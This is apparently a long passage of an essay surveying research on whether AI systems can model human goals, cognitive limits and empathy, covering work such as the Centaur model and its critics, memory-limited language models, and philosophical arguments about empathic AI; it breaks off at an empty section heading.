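We can usually tell whether a nurse means well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation. In *anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2*, a post on an AI safety research forum, Armstrong suggests that these assumptions come from an evolved capacity for empathy that works in much the same way in all humans. This capacity also leads us to see motives in the weather and the stock market. Armstrong expects that humans and aliens would misjudge each other's motives, however much information each side had.

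If people do share a planner, simulation theory explains how that helps. I can keep my own planner fixed and ask what I would have to want in order to act as you did. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, built a small AI system that works in a similar way. They tested it in a simulated world of 15 by 15 squares:

1. They trained one agent to collect food and another to reach the lower-left edge.
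2. They built an observer out of the food-collecting agent, with a penalty for departing too far from how that agent perceived and valued the world.
3. The observer watched the other agent heading for the edge, along with a decoy that moved at random. Nobody told it which was which.
4. They then had the observer play the edge game itself.

The observer soon did far better than random movement and came close to matching the agent it had watched. Kuhn and colleagues do not report a comparison with an observer that started from scratch, so the experiment does not show that the likeness was necessary. They also have not tested agents that are less alike. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) proposes that an observer should begin by modelling others on itself, then correct the model as evidence comes in.

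The agents in Kuhn's experiment were alike in how they chose actions, and it did not matter whether they could tire, suffer or die. The same may be true of the observer on the ward. If it has aims, it knows what it is to choose something to serve an aim. It can assume that the nurse chooses this way too, and so reject the idea that she is a malicious bungler or a creature of habit. It would still have to learn how fatigue affects her choices, but Jacob and colleagues show that an observer with a suitable model can estimate at least some limits from behaviour.

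People are also less alike in this respect than the argument suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In other studies, people disagreed about which choice was rational and described their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

The observer could also ask the nurse what she wants. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a result that shows why this might help. If two situations would produce exactly the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the situations, and more records of the same kind will not help. A reliable statement of what the person prefers can show which action is right.

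But the observer first has to know that the statement is reliable. Talking is also behaviour, so the malicious bungler would say she wants her patients to recover, just as the well-meaning nurse would. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong compares this to a dishonest politician's speech, from which we learn little if we take it literally. The observer must assume that people mostly mean what they say. It does not need to be human to do so, and its designers could build the assumption in.

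They could also give it labelled examples of wants and biases. In Armstrong's optimistic case, a few examples would be enough for an AI system to make sense of everything people have written about wants and biases. In his pessimistic case, the two are so entangled in the brain that the system would go wrong as soon as it went beyond its examples. Sammy Martin suggests in a comment on the post that a system could compare what people do with what they approve of, since biases often affect the two differently. The smoker's disapproval of smoking is evidence of this kind.

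Another commenter on Armstrong's post about aliens argues that they could learn what human motivation is from labelled examples, as we learn what a doorknob is, without having motives or biases like ours. Armstrong answers that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that we put on agents. The commenter replies with the example of a new factory worker who hears a colleague say from time to time that a machine is "flooping". The worker gradually learns what the word means, despite borderline cases, and aliens could learn what "wants to take a walk" means in the same way. If Armstrong is right about goals, the perfect predictor has missed no fact about the nurse but has failed to interpret her as people would. The aliens might be able to learn that kind of interpretation from examples.

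Brain science might provide another way to find out what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong hand in a poker game with Bob. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. If we could see that she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was high, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

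This works only if we know which state of her brain is the estimate from the cards. To find it, a scientist could look for a state that changes when the cards change but not when Bob's manner does. To conclude that Alice wants to win, the scientist would still have to assume that she isn't trying to lose and doing it badly. But the scientist would not need to have played poker or been attracted to anyone.

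## 2020 to 2026: models that predict people without human limits of memory and computation

The observer could tell what the chess player wanted only by knowing that the player could see just three moves ahead. The limit caused a mistake in that example, but some philosophers and psychologists think many of the things human minds do well are also ways of coping with too little time, memory and computation.

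### Minds shaped by their limits

Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that philosophers had built their theories of belief around an ideal agent who could not exist, one who draws every sound inference from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. Even checking n logically independent beliefs for contradictions with a truth table requires 2ⁿ lines. Cherniak calculated that a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would still not have finished the table for 138 beliefs after 20 billion years.

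Cherniak therefore required only that a rational agent do some, not necessarily all, of the things that make sense given their beliefs and desires. He explained that people miss things because they can think about only a little at a time, and everything else stays in long-term memory until they retrieve it. In one of his examples, a man who knows that flames ignite petrol, and who has no wish to die, lights a match to see whether his tank is empty. He has all the beliefs he needs but doesn't bring them together in time. An observer that never forgot anything, and assumed the man reasoned the same way it did, would conclude that he wanted to die.

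Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, goes further and tries to derive the main features of human intelligence from three limits.

Limited time explains why we learn quickly. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have been killed before seeing that many. Even a long and safe life gives a person less than a million hours of experience. The only way to learn more from a fixed amount of data is to start with better expectations, which computer scientists call inductive biases. Machines can instead be given more data. The language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), which would take a person more than 5,000 years to say aloud. The length of a life also affects when to stop exploring. Information is more useful to someone who will have many chances to use it, so people should explore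 when young and rely on what they know when old. By this reasoning, a being that expected to live for ever would have much less reason to stop exploring.

Limited computation explains why we break problems into parts. Computers have shown that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's cube, but the shortest solutions have so little structure that listing them takes a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and have intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. A machine with enough computation can plan all the way to the end without such goals. Griffiths thinks this is why some AI moves in the board game Go seem alien to experts, who look for the subgoal behind a move when there may not be one.

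Limited communication explains culture. If we could copy the contents of one brain into another, a person's death would matter less, because somebody else could carry on with their experience. Since we can't, we have to talk, teach and write. Griffiths compares this process to an algorithm called a particle filter. Each person holds one hypothesis, and the next generation tends to learn from the people whose hypotheses best explained the evidence. Over time, the population approximates a calculation that no single member could carry out.

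A mind with limited computation also has to decide how much to think before it acts. Resource rationality treats this as a problem with a best solution. Let c be a piece of thinking, a an action, and E_c[u | a] how good the action can be expected to be, according to the estimates that c produces. The best thinking is whatever maximises

maxₐ E_c[u | a] − cost(c).

Suppose that going over a dose in her head raises the expected value of the nurse's decision from 90 to 94. Early in the shift, the effort this takes counts as 2 on the same scale, so it is worth doing. By the eleventh hour it counts as 6, so it isn't. In this invented example, the same lapse can look careless to an observer that thinks without effort and sensible to one that takes her effort into account. But anyone free to choose how much the effort counts can make almost any behaviour look optimal, much as Armstrong and Mindermann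 could find a planner to go with any reward. The theory therefore explains the nurse's lapse only if there is independent evidence of how much effort thinking takes her.

Griffiths's derivations are plausible but cannot be a complete explanation, because other animals, which he says are under the same three limits, have no libraries. The derivations do strongly support premise 1 of the case against the tireless observer, that people's limits shape what they think and choose. They don't support premise 2, that an observer has to grasp those limits from within. An immortal who knew that people die and cannot copy their brains could work out as easily as we can that they will need teachers.

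### Centaur

Griffiths was also one of the 40 scientists behind Centaur, the nearest thing so far to a direct test of how well a system can predict people without having their limits. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, describe how they made it:

1. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language, including what each participant saw and did. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices.
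2. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from the company Meta, and left its existing parameters alone. They added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the original number.
3. They trained the new parameters on 90% of the participants, counting only errors in predicting people's choices and ignoring the rest of the text.
4. They tested the model on the other 10%. At each point it had the record of everything a participant had seen and done so far, and had to predict the next choice.

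A model's error on each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made, so a lower score is better. The average error was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training, and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur's advantage was modest but very consistent. It beat the specialist models in all but one experiment. Critics give the count as 159 out of 160, although Binz and colleagues had specialist models for most, but not all, of the experiments.

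Centaur also did well on experiments it had not seen. After training on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, it predicted people's choices in a version about magic carpets. When a gambling task with two slot machines gained a third, Centaur's error was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialist model. It also predicted answers to logic questions better than Llama did, though Psych-101 contains no logic questions. In another study, participants had to predict the moves of either human players or an artificial player with matching statistics. Like the participants, Centaur did much better with the humans, predicting 64% of their moves and 35% of the artificial player's.

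People usually take longer over a choice when they are less sure of it. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict how long people had taken. This accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the specialist models. Centaur can therefore help predict which decisions take people longer, even though nothing slows it down in the same way.

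### What the critics found

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers called Centaur "absurd" in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a *Science* news story by O'Grady (2025). Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually recall about seven. They also got it to respond in 1 millisecond, far faster than anyone can react. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the model's lack of even the most basic constraints on human cognition.

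Centaur's digit-recall result matters more than its reaction-time result, because it processes only text and has no reaction times of its own. A model can avoid predicting that a participant would recall 256 digits either by being unable to recall them itself or by representing the fact that people can't. Centaur did neither in this test. Its answer was wrong because it didn't represent the human limit, and sharing that limit would have been only one way to correct it.

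Centaur's memory comes from the kind of language model it is built on. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six such models, including a version of Llama 3.1 70B. All six could repeat 50 digits almost without error, but reversing digits was harder. Llama 3.1 70B correctly reversed 83% of 15-digit lists, and one of the smaller models reversed none. People can usually reverse about five digits.

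The same models did worse than people on a card-sorting test. The player has to work out an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. People typically get 70–80% right, and all the models scored well below that. Language models therefore have different limits from ours, so they may have trouble predicting some human failures and may also fail in ways of their own.

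Other critics asked what Centaur had used to make its predictions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which it had done best and altered the text it received. They removed the instructions in one condition, and in another they removed everything except the participant's choices, leaving a string of letters. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

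A model that followed the instructions would have answered J and predicted people's choices very badly. Centaur kept predicting what people had actually chosen. It still beat the specialist models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the letters. It did best with the original text, so it was using some of the information about the task. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

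The misleading instruction is weaker evidence for this than the string of letters. Centaur had to predict what a participant would do, and the record showed that the participant was plainly not answering J every time. A sensible human reader would also have expected that person to carry on as before. With the string of letters, a model that picks up people's habits, such as repeating their last choice or alternating, has learned something true about them, but it could do so without understanding what they were choosing between. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu likewise attribute much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns, and report that it did worse than the specialist models on some tasks when they removed the history of choices.

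Relying on a person's past choices is a particular problem when the model has to act alone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain this with a choice between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often until their payout rates swap halfway through. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right nearly every time, missing only the switches, but it will never switch when it plays by itself.

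When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In a second gambling task, people explore more when they have more turns left, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect, which Griffiths's account of limited time would lead us to expect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in the same task, but they compared overall scores and a measure of interest in uncertain options. On the card-sorting test, Centaur also made more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

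In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) complain more generally that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". A good theory of the mind rules out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as the years pass. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce either pattern if trained on suitable data, so it doesn't explain why people show neither.

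Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that other language models, which were given a description of one of the tasks but not trained on it, fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur in some comparisons. They call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer from matching behaviour that a machine works as people do. They are right, but a system that works differently from people may still correctly represent how they work. To find out whether Centaur does, researchers would have to look inside it or test it on cases where a correct representation would change its behaviour, as Bowers did with the digits.

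### The replies

Binz conceded part of this from the start. When Zimmer (2025) of the *New York Times* asked whether the model pointed to a new theory of the mind, Binz said that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box", but hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories. In Whalen's *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*, Binz added that other researchers needed to validate the model and that this was probably the worst version there would ever be. Binz and colleagues did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's results before Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, said in that article that the results do not refute the research programme but "shift the burden of proof".

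The original paper also shows how a model that predicts people's choices without explaining them could help others find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each with good or bad ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used another AI system, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a hypothesis about how people were choosing. The hypothesis was that people counted the good ratings and followed the most reliable expert when there was a tie. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

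The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of them, people had taken the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that weighed both considerations scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone can read it. This is evidence against the claim that prediction is useless for explanation, though here the people who read the rule do the understanding.

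Later work has made the opaque model less necessary. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Milena Rmus, another of Centaur's authors, and colleagues had a language model write theories of people's choices as short computer programs. They report that the programs did as well as Centaur or better. Such a program can describe a human limit, such as how fast a memory fades, without having that limit itself. The dataset has also grown. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, which has 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and includes studies of children and of people in different cultures.

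### Giving a language model a bad memory

If Centaur's critics are right that it lacks human constraints, one remedy is to add them. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. The tasks ranged from repeating digits to retelling a story and finding a route on a map from memory. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20, the longest list in the test.

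The researchers then tried to make the models more human in two ways. One was to tell them. They asked each model to imitate a person in a psychology experiment, and in another version reminded it that people have limited memories and make mistakes. The other was to take information away:

1. The model reads the material and can write notes in a memory with four slots, about the number of chunks that psychologists think people can keep in mind.
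2. If all four slots are full, it has to delete or overwrite a note to add another.
3. The researchers remove the original material.
4. The model answers from its notes alone.

Wang and colleagues measured humanlikeness by comparing the distribution of human scores on each task with the distribution of the model's scores. A humanlikeness of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

Telling the models to be forgetful mostly failed. Asking them to imitate a person made no difference to their digit scores, and the reminder about memory helped only a few. In a task about who had moved to which city, both instructions made GPT-5.4 less like people, by 0.13. Instructions helped many of the models only in retelling a story. The four slots worked better, especially on tests of short-term memory. They raised humanlikeness by up to 0.61 for digits and up to 0.26 for recognising words. The benefit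 varied more when the models answered questions about a passage. Llama 3 8B, a small model, gained 0.29, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained nothing.

A model can match people's scores and still make different errors. When people got a list of digits wrong, they gave the right number of digits 55% of the time. Models with only the reminder did so 87% of the time, typically changing a digit or two in the middle. Models with four slots tended to lose the end of the list. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time for people, 56% for models with only the reminder, and 94% for models with four slots.

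Wang and colleagues also tested whether a forgetful model simulates a learner better. They wrote ten fictional biographies in four versions each, for example with harder vocabulary or with the important facts repeated. A hundred people read one version each and answered questions from memory. The researchers then used each model's mistakes to predict which of two texts people would remember better. With four slots, Llama 3 8B's predictions were right about 65% of the time, compared with 47% without the slots and 50% for guessing. This was the best result, and the other models did not improve consistently, so the evidence that such simulators would help a teacher is still weak.

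*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) reports a similar test with far more people. It used 71,789 answers to reading questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils, mostly aged 8 to 11. The models were meant to match half of these pupils, who got 68.7% of their questions right. Six language models, told to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who may make mistakes, got between 95.6% and 98.5%. The more capable models were generally less like children. Random guessing got 37.8%, but the spread of its scores was closer to the children's than any model's was.

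Balog and Bakken then made the models write down at most four facts from each text, took the text away, and asked the questions. The gap between the children's average score and the model's fell from 28 percentage points to 4 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 29 to 3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They took the limit of four from earlier research on memory and did not adjust it to fit the children's answers, so the result is not open to the objection to resource rationality that a theorist who is free to choose the cognitive limits can explain anything.

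The models were much less accurate at matching which questions the children got wrong. A perfect match in question difficulty would give a correlation of 1, and two halves of the real pupils, compared with each other, reached 0.90. The models with four facts reached between 0.22 and 0.38. A version that looked for two facts relevant to each question did better, reaching 0.46 at best, but its average scores stayed much too high.

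Balog and Bakken also tried discarding facts at random instead of letting the model choose the most important ones. This worked about as well, so the improvement came from having less information and hardly depended on which facts were missing. They therefore claim only that restricting the amount of information improves the match with real pupils, not that the model reads or remembers as a child does.

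### Sharing the limit or representing it

A language model with four slots partly represents a child's limit and partly has a limit of its own. While reading, it has the whole text and selects what to keep, so it at most represents the child's limit. Once the text is gone, the model is itself limited, because it has only its notes and cannot look up an answer they leave out, however capable it is. The person running the program could change the four slots to forty, which nobody can do for a child, but until then the missing facts are as unavailable to the model as they are to someone who has forgotten them.

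The model shares very little else with the child. It has an adult's vocabulary, can rule out implausible answers, and doesn't get bored or tired. Its notes are also accurate, whereas children misremember. Wang and colleagues want simulators with "the same resource limitations as humans" in other areas too, such as reasoning, and each added limit would give the simulators more in common with people.

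The failure of instructions is only weak support for the strong form of the shared-limits claim. Most of the models became forgetful only when somebody made them forget, but the instructions had told them very little about human memory. When Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the full results of five people on the same task, it performed more like people than it had under any of the instructions, for both digits and words. Results from a different memory task did not help. The model needed accurate and specific information about the limit, and it could use that information with its own memory intact.

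People don't automatically know the extent of their own limits. They have always had small short-term memories, but it took experiments to estimate the size. A nurse who forgets things at the end of a shift doesn't learn from this how many she forgets, and may not realize she has forgotten any.

The weak form has better support. Removing the text produced more humanlike scores than a general description of human forgetting did, and it was much easier than writing a full theory of memory. This is the advantage that simulation theorists claim for using a similar mind as a model. On the ward, an observer with a four-slot memory might forget messages about as often as the nurse does, though, like a forgetful colleague, perhaps not the same ones. Knowing how often the nurse forgets would help someone decide how many warnings to give in a shift.

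## 2022 to 2026: whether empathy needs a body and something at stake

An observer that knows how often the nurse forgets can remind her at the right times, and her patients will be safer. She may still feel that nothing on the ward understands her. People who want to be understood often also want to be taken seriously, as Ava did when Mia answered "Noted". Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a being with nothing to lose can take someone seriously.

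### Participants and objects

Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, distinguished two attitudes we can take towards a person. In the participant attitude, we are involved with them and care what they feel and intend towards us. If someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way that I don't resent the accident. Gratitude, forgiveness and the love between adults also belong to this attitude. In the objective attitude, we see the person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. We may pity or fear them, but we cannot resent them, and we can only pretend to reason with them.

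Strawson says that when we take the objective attitude to an ordinary person, we concentrate on understanding "how he works", often to decide what to do about him. That describes the observer on the ward quite well. An observer can therefore have an excellent model of someone's limits without treating them as a person, and having the model may even make the observer less likely to treat them as one.

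Strawson's account of excuses suggests why. If the nurse wrongly believed the pharmacy had verified the dose, we can say she didn't know. We stop blaming her but go on treating her as a responsible colleague. If we say instead that she has been under great strain, or wasn't herself, we suspend our ordinary reactions to her for a while. A manager who attributes the lapse to the eleventh hour of her shift may be right about the cause and still be treating her as a staffing problem, though she might prefer that to blame. Strawson thought we all take this objective attitude at times, for instance to escape the strains of involvement, but human beings cannot keep it up for long. Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, notes that philosophers widely regard Strawson's account of the participant attitude as incomplete.

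The participant attitude may not require human limits. A being that nobody could hurt or help would have no reason to feel resentment or gratitude on its own behalf. But Strawson also described attitudes that we take on behalf of others, such as indignation at an injury to a stranger, and attitudes to our own conduct, such as guilt. He thought that anyone who had some of these three types of attitude without a trace of the rest would be "a moral idiot or a saint". An invulnerable being might be the saint, since it could be indignant that the hospital had left the nurse without a colleague, and feel obliged to help her, though it had never been injured itself.

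### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that a system to which nothing matters could not even follow what people say. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, summarises his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language". In one example, a man called Khoja sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, then comes loose, and Khoja falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having returned it there. The story never mentions a reflection, so a reader has to grasp the whole situation to see what is funny.

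Haugeland thought that understanding also requires a sense of self, which experiences can enlarge or diminish. He argued that computers have no such sense because they "don't give a damn". If so, a computer would miss things like Khoja's pride or, on the ward, the fear of looking incompetent. The limitation it lacks is vulnerability to a kind of harm that need not involve the body. Haugeland's conclusion is about comprehension, so a computer without this vulnerability should make mistakes.

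Language models can now explain why the Khoja story is funny and why a character is ashamed. This counts against Haugeland if he meant that a system must care about something to get such questions right. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) defends a version of Haugeland's argument that does not depend on models getting these questions wrong. Lemelin holds that a system can't understand anything unless it cares and can take responsibility. But if no answer a model gives could count against this view, the dispute is partly about which achievements deserve to be called understanding.

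In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that engineers might build machines that care. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and so on within certain bounds or they die, and Man and Damasio regard feelings as a mental expression of how well the body is doing this. They suggested building soft-bodied robots, full of sensors, that would have to keep themselves in working order. Things could then go well or badly for the robots themselves, and they might develop something like feelings.

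Even if this worked, a robot that cared about its own punctures might not care about a nurse's exhaustion. Scheler's cruel person has a vulnerable body too. Responding to someone as a person who matters requires caring about their troubles, which need not threaten you. A father waiting outside an operating theatre has a great deal at stake, though he is in no danger himself. *Why care resists coding* (2026) discusses philosophers who base the ethics of care on shared human vulnerability. Some of them also warn that empathy can make us project our own feelings onto others, and a being that knew vulnerability only from its own case could do the same.

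### The argument from medicine

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is impossible, immoral or both. They accept that AI may become very good at cognitive empathy, but compare such a system to a psychopath, who can read people's emotions without feeling remorse. They think AI must lack emotional empathy. A clinician who has it responds emotionally as the patient's feelings shift, and this response guides the clinician in imagining what the moment is like for that particular patient.

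They cite research suggesting that this improves care. Patients often begin with a hint, such as saying anxiously that a headache kept coming back, and say more only if the doctor seems to respond. The details can change the diagnosis, such as whether a patient became exhausted and then depressed or the other way round. Patients are also more likely to follow treatment if the doctor seems genuinely worried about them, and they cope better with a cancer diagnosis if the doctor seems to empathise.

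All of these benefits depend on how the doctor seems to the patient. Montemayor and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the person giving empathy need not have any particular conscious feelings. So they need another reason why a system that seems attentive would not be enough. One reason they give is that AI has no intention to help, so any help it gave would be accidental. This is unconvincing, because a system's success is not an accident if it reliably picks out what patients need and would pick out something else if their needs were different.

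Their other reason is about sincerity. A patient who believes the software is worried about them is deceived, and one who knows it isn't will probably not get the same benefits. This is a better argument, though they concede that researchers still need to test whether patients who know benefit less. They also fear that cash-strapped hospitals will describe software as empathic, and that patients will come to expect less empathy from people.

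*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) objects that requiring AI to feel sets a higher standard than medicine usually sets for doctors. Health care generally defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) takes the middle position that the requirements depend on the task. A care assistant may only have to be helpful, but patients in psychotherapy or long-term treatment for chronic illness are thought to need a sense that someone truly cares about them.

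Some patients may also say more to a machine. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant said that past trauma made certain topics hard to speak about, but another did not want to tell a human doctor certain things for fear of being judged. That second participant might give a more accurate history to a listener with no opinion of them than to a sympathetic doctor.

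### Empathy that costs nothing

Perry (2023) bases the argument in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* on the time and energy that empathy takes. People have limited amounts of both, so when someone spends them on me, I learn that I matter to that person in particular. I cannot learn this from a reply that takes an AI system no effort.

The argument is easier to assess with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose that 80% of the people who care about me would visit me in hospital, and 10% of those who don't. A visit then multiplies the odds that the visitor cares about me by

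P(visit | cares) / P(visit | does not care) = 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.

A program that sends every patient the same sympathetic message would send it whether or not it cared, so the message doesn't change the odds that it cares. A visit is better evidence of caring because it takes time and effort, and most people who don't care won't make one.

In De Gruyter's *What Artificial Intelligence Will Never Be Able to Achieve*, the philosopher László Kovács gives a version of the argument that depends on mortality. He argues that people who visit a sick friend give up part of their lives, which are the most precious thing they have. An AI assistant has no limited lifetime to give up, so Kovács concludes that it cannot express the feeling that somebody is important to it. But an immortal that could be in only one place at a time would also give something up to make the visit. The visit shows that the friend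 is important because the visitor could have spent the afternoon elsewhere, and this would be true however many afternoons the visitor had left.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people also use empathy to predict what a relationship will be like. If a new neighbour sits up with me after a bereavement, I expect us to become closer and to get more help from them in future. Empathy that takes little effort or is automated is a worse guide to this. The conclusion is again about sincerity and commitment, and does not address whether the reply is accurate. A program might describe my grief better than my neighbour can and still give me no reason to expect anyone's support the following week.

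### Awareness of death

Yacobi (2025), in *The Ontological Barrier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI lacks something more basic, an awareness of its own mortality. Yacobi draws on Martin Heidegger, who held that knowing we will die affects how we live, and on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that we understand the world through our bodies. On this view, exhaustion, illness and ageing teach people what it means to be mortal. AI experiences none of these, so Yacobi concludes that it cannot comprehend death or fully grasp human experience. Yacobi also concludes that AI should not replace people in making ethical or judicial judgements.

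This conclusion covers both feeling and comprehension, but the argument supports only the part about feeling. Something that will never die presumably doesn't know what it is like to face its own death, but it might still work out why a man with a terminal illness writes to a brother he hasn't spoken to for years. To do so, it would have to represent what the man believes about the time he has left and what he would regret leaving unsaid.

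Heidegger's idea is also mainly about how people understand their own lives. He thought people could avoid thinking about death and simply do what society expected. If understanding other people required awareness of one's own death, people who avoid thinking about it should be bad at understanding their friends, and Yacobi gives no evidence that they are.

### The advantages of not getting tired

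In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help people, leaving aside whether AI can really empathise. They argue that some human limits make people worse at providing support. People tire of empathising, avoid empathising with strangers, and empathise more readily with members of their own ethnic or religious group. They may also treat others unfairly to help someone they empathise with. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on prompts based on classic experiments, it showed none of these tendencies. These tests were informal and provide little evidence about other systems or long conversations.

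A colleague on the ward may have no patience left at the end of her own shift to hear about the nurse's. The observer would listen for as long as the nurse wanted, so it could be more reliable than the colleague at finding out her reasons, even if its patience showed no special regard for her.

Inzlicht and colleagues also warn that people who get used to a listener that never tires may come to think less of friends who do, and end up lonelier. They add that a system that supports everyone unconditionally may encourage someone who is behaving badly. The psychologist Desmond Ong similarly says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026) that human connection requires disagreement and feedback. A friend with limited patience will eventually tell you that you are in the wrong, though a designer could presumably build a tireless system that did this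 too.

### How people receive it

*User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* is a feasibility study of a chatbot designed to help people rethink stressful situations. Some participants objected to the chatbot being an AI, not to anything in the conversation. One did not trust software that cannot feel emotions, and another said that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". But a third participant found the message kind despite knowing it was automated. The researchers had not asked about attitudes to AI, so the comments show that these reactions exist but not how common they are.

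Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, measured such preferences by letting people choose. The first study had 152 participants and went like this:

1. Participants read about a misfortune, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep, and imagined that it had happened to them.
2. They chose between two decks of cards, labelled "HUMAN" and "AI".
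3. They read a reply that really did come from the source they had chosen. Five undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, and ChatGPT-4o had written the others.
4. They rated the reply on seven-point scales, for example for how cared for it made them feel.

Each participant did this 20 times. They chose the human deck 57% of the time, but rated the AI replies 0.89 points higher on average. A second study, of 196 students, produced almost the same results.

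In a third study, the human replies came from crisis responders and from members of the public whom raters had judged highly empathetic. Participants chose the human deck 62% of the time, and the AI replies scored only about 0.2 points higher. Much of the earlier gap may therefore have come from using research assistants, who had each written 40 replies to fictional people. A fourth study used situations from the lives of 148 participants. Wenger and colleagues draw the same general conclusion from all four studies.

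Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies, even though they knew which replies it had written. This is a problem for the argument that people value empathy because it takes effort, if they judge effort by how detailed and careful a reply is. But in the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.09 more points for feeling heard when a person had written the reply, and only 0.72 when the AI had. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments in which perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

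*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read other people's short first-person descriptions of good and bad events and compared two replies to each, one from GPT-4 and one from a person. In the third experiment, which had 247 participants, the human replies came from five volunteers at Toronto crisis lines. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AI replies 4.08 for compassion on average and the volunteers' replies 3.47.

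When participants didn't know who had written each reply, the AI led by 0.83 points and they preferred its reply in 74% of pairs. When they did know, its lead was 0.38 points and they preferred its reply in 62% of pairs. The volunteers normally help callers by telephone, where they can listen and respond, so a single written reply may not show what they do best. In a separate comparison, raters found the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of members of the public the researchers had selected for empathy.

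In an earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues (2024), which both of these papers describe, participants wrote about a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply from either a person or an AI system. Each reply was labeled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. The AI replies made participants feel more heard and understood, and participants also rated them as more accurate. But people felt less heard when they thought an AI had replied. When the labels were true, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by both.

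### Why the ratings do not measure understanding

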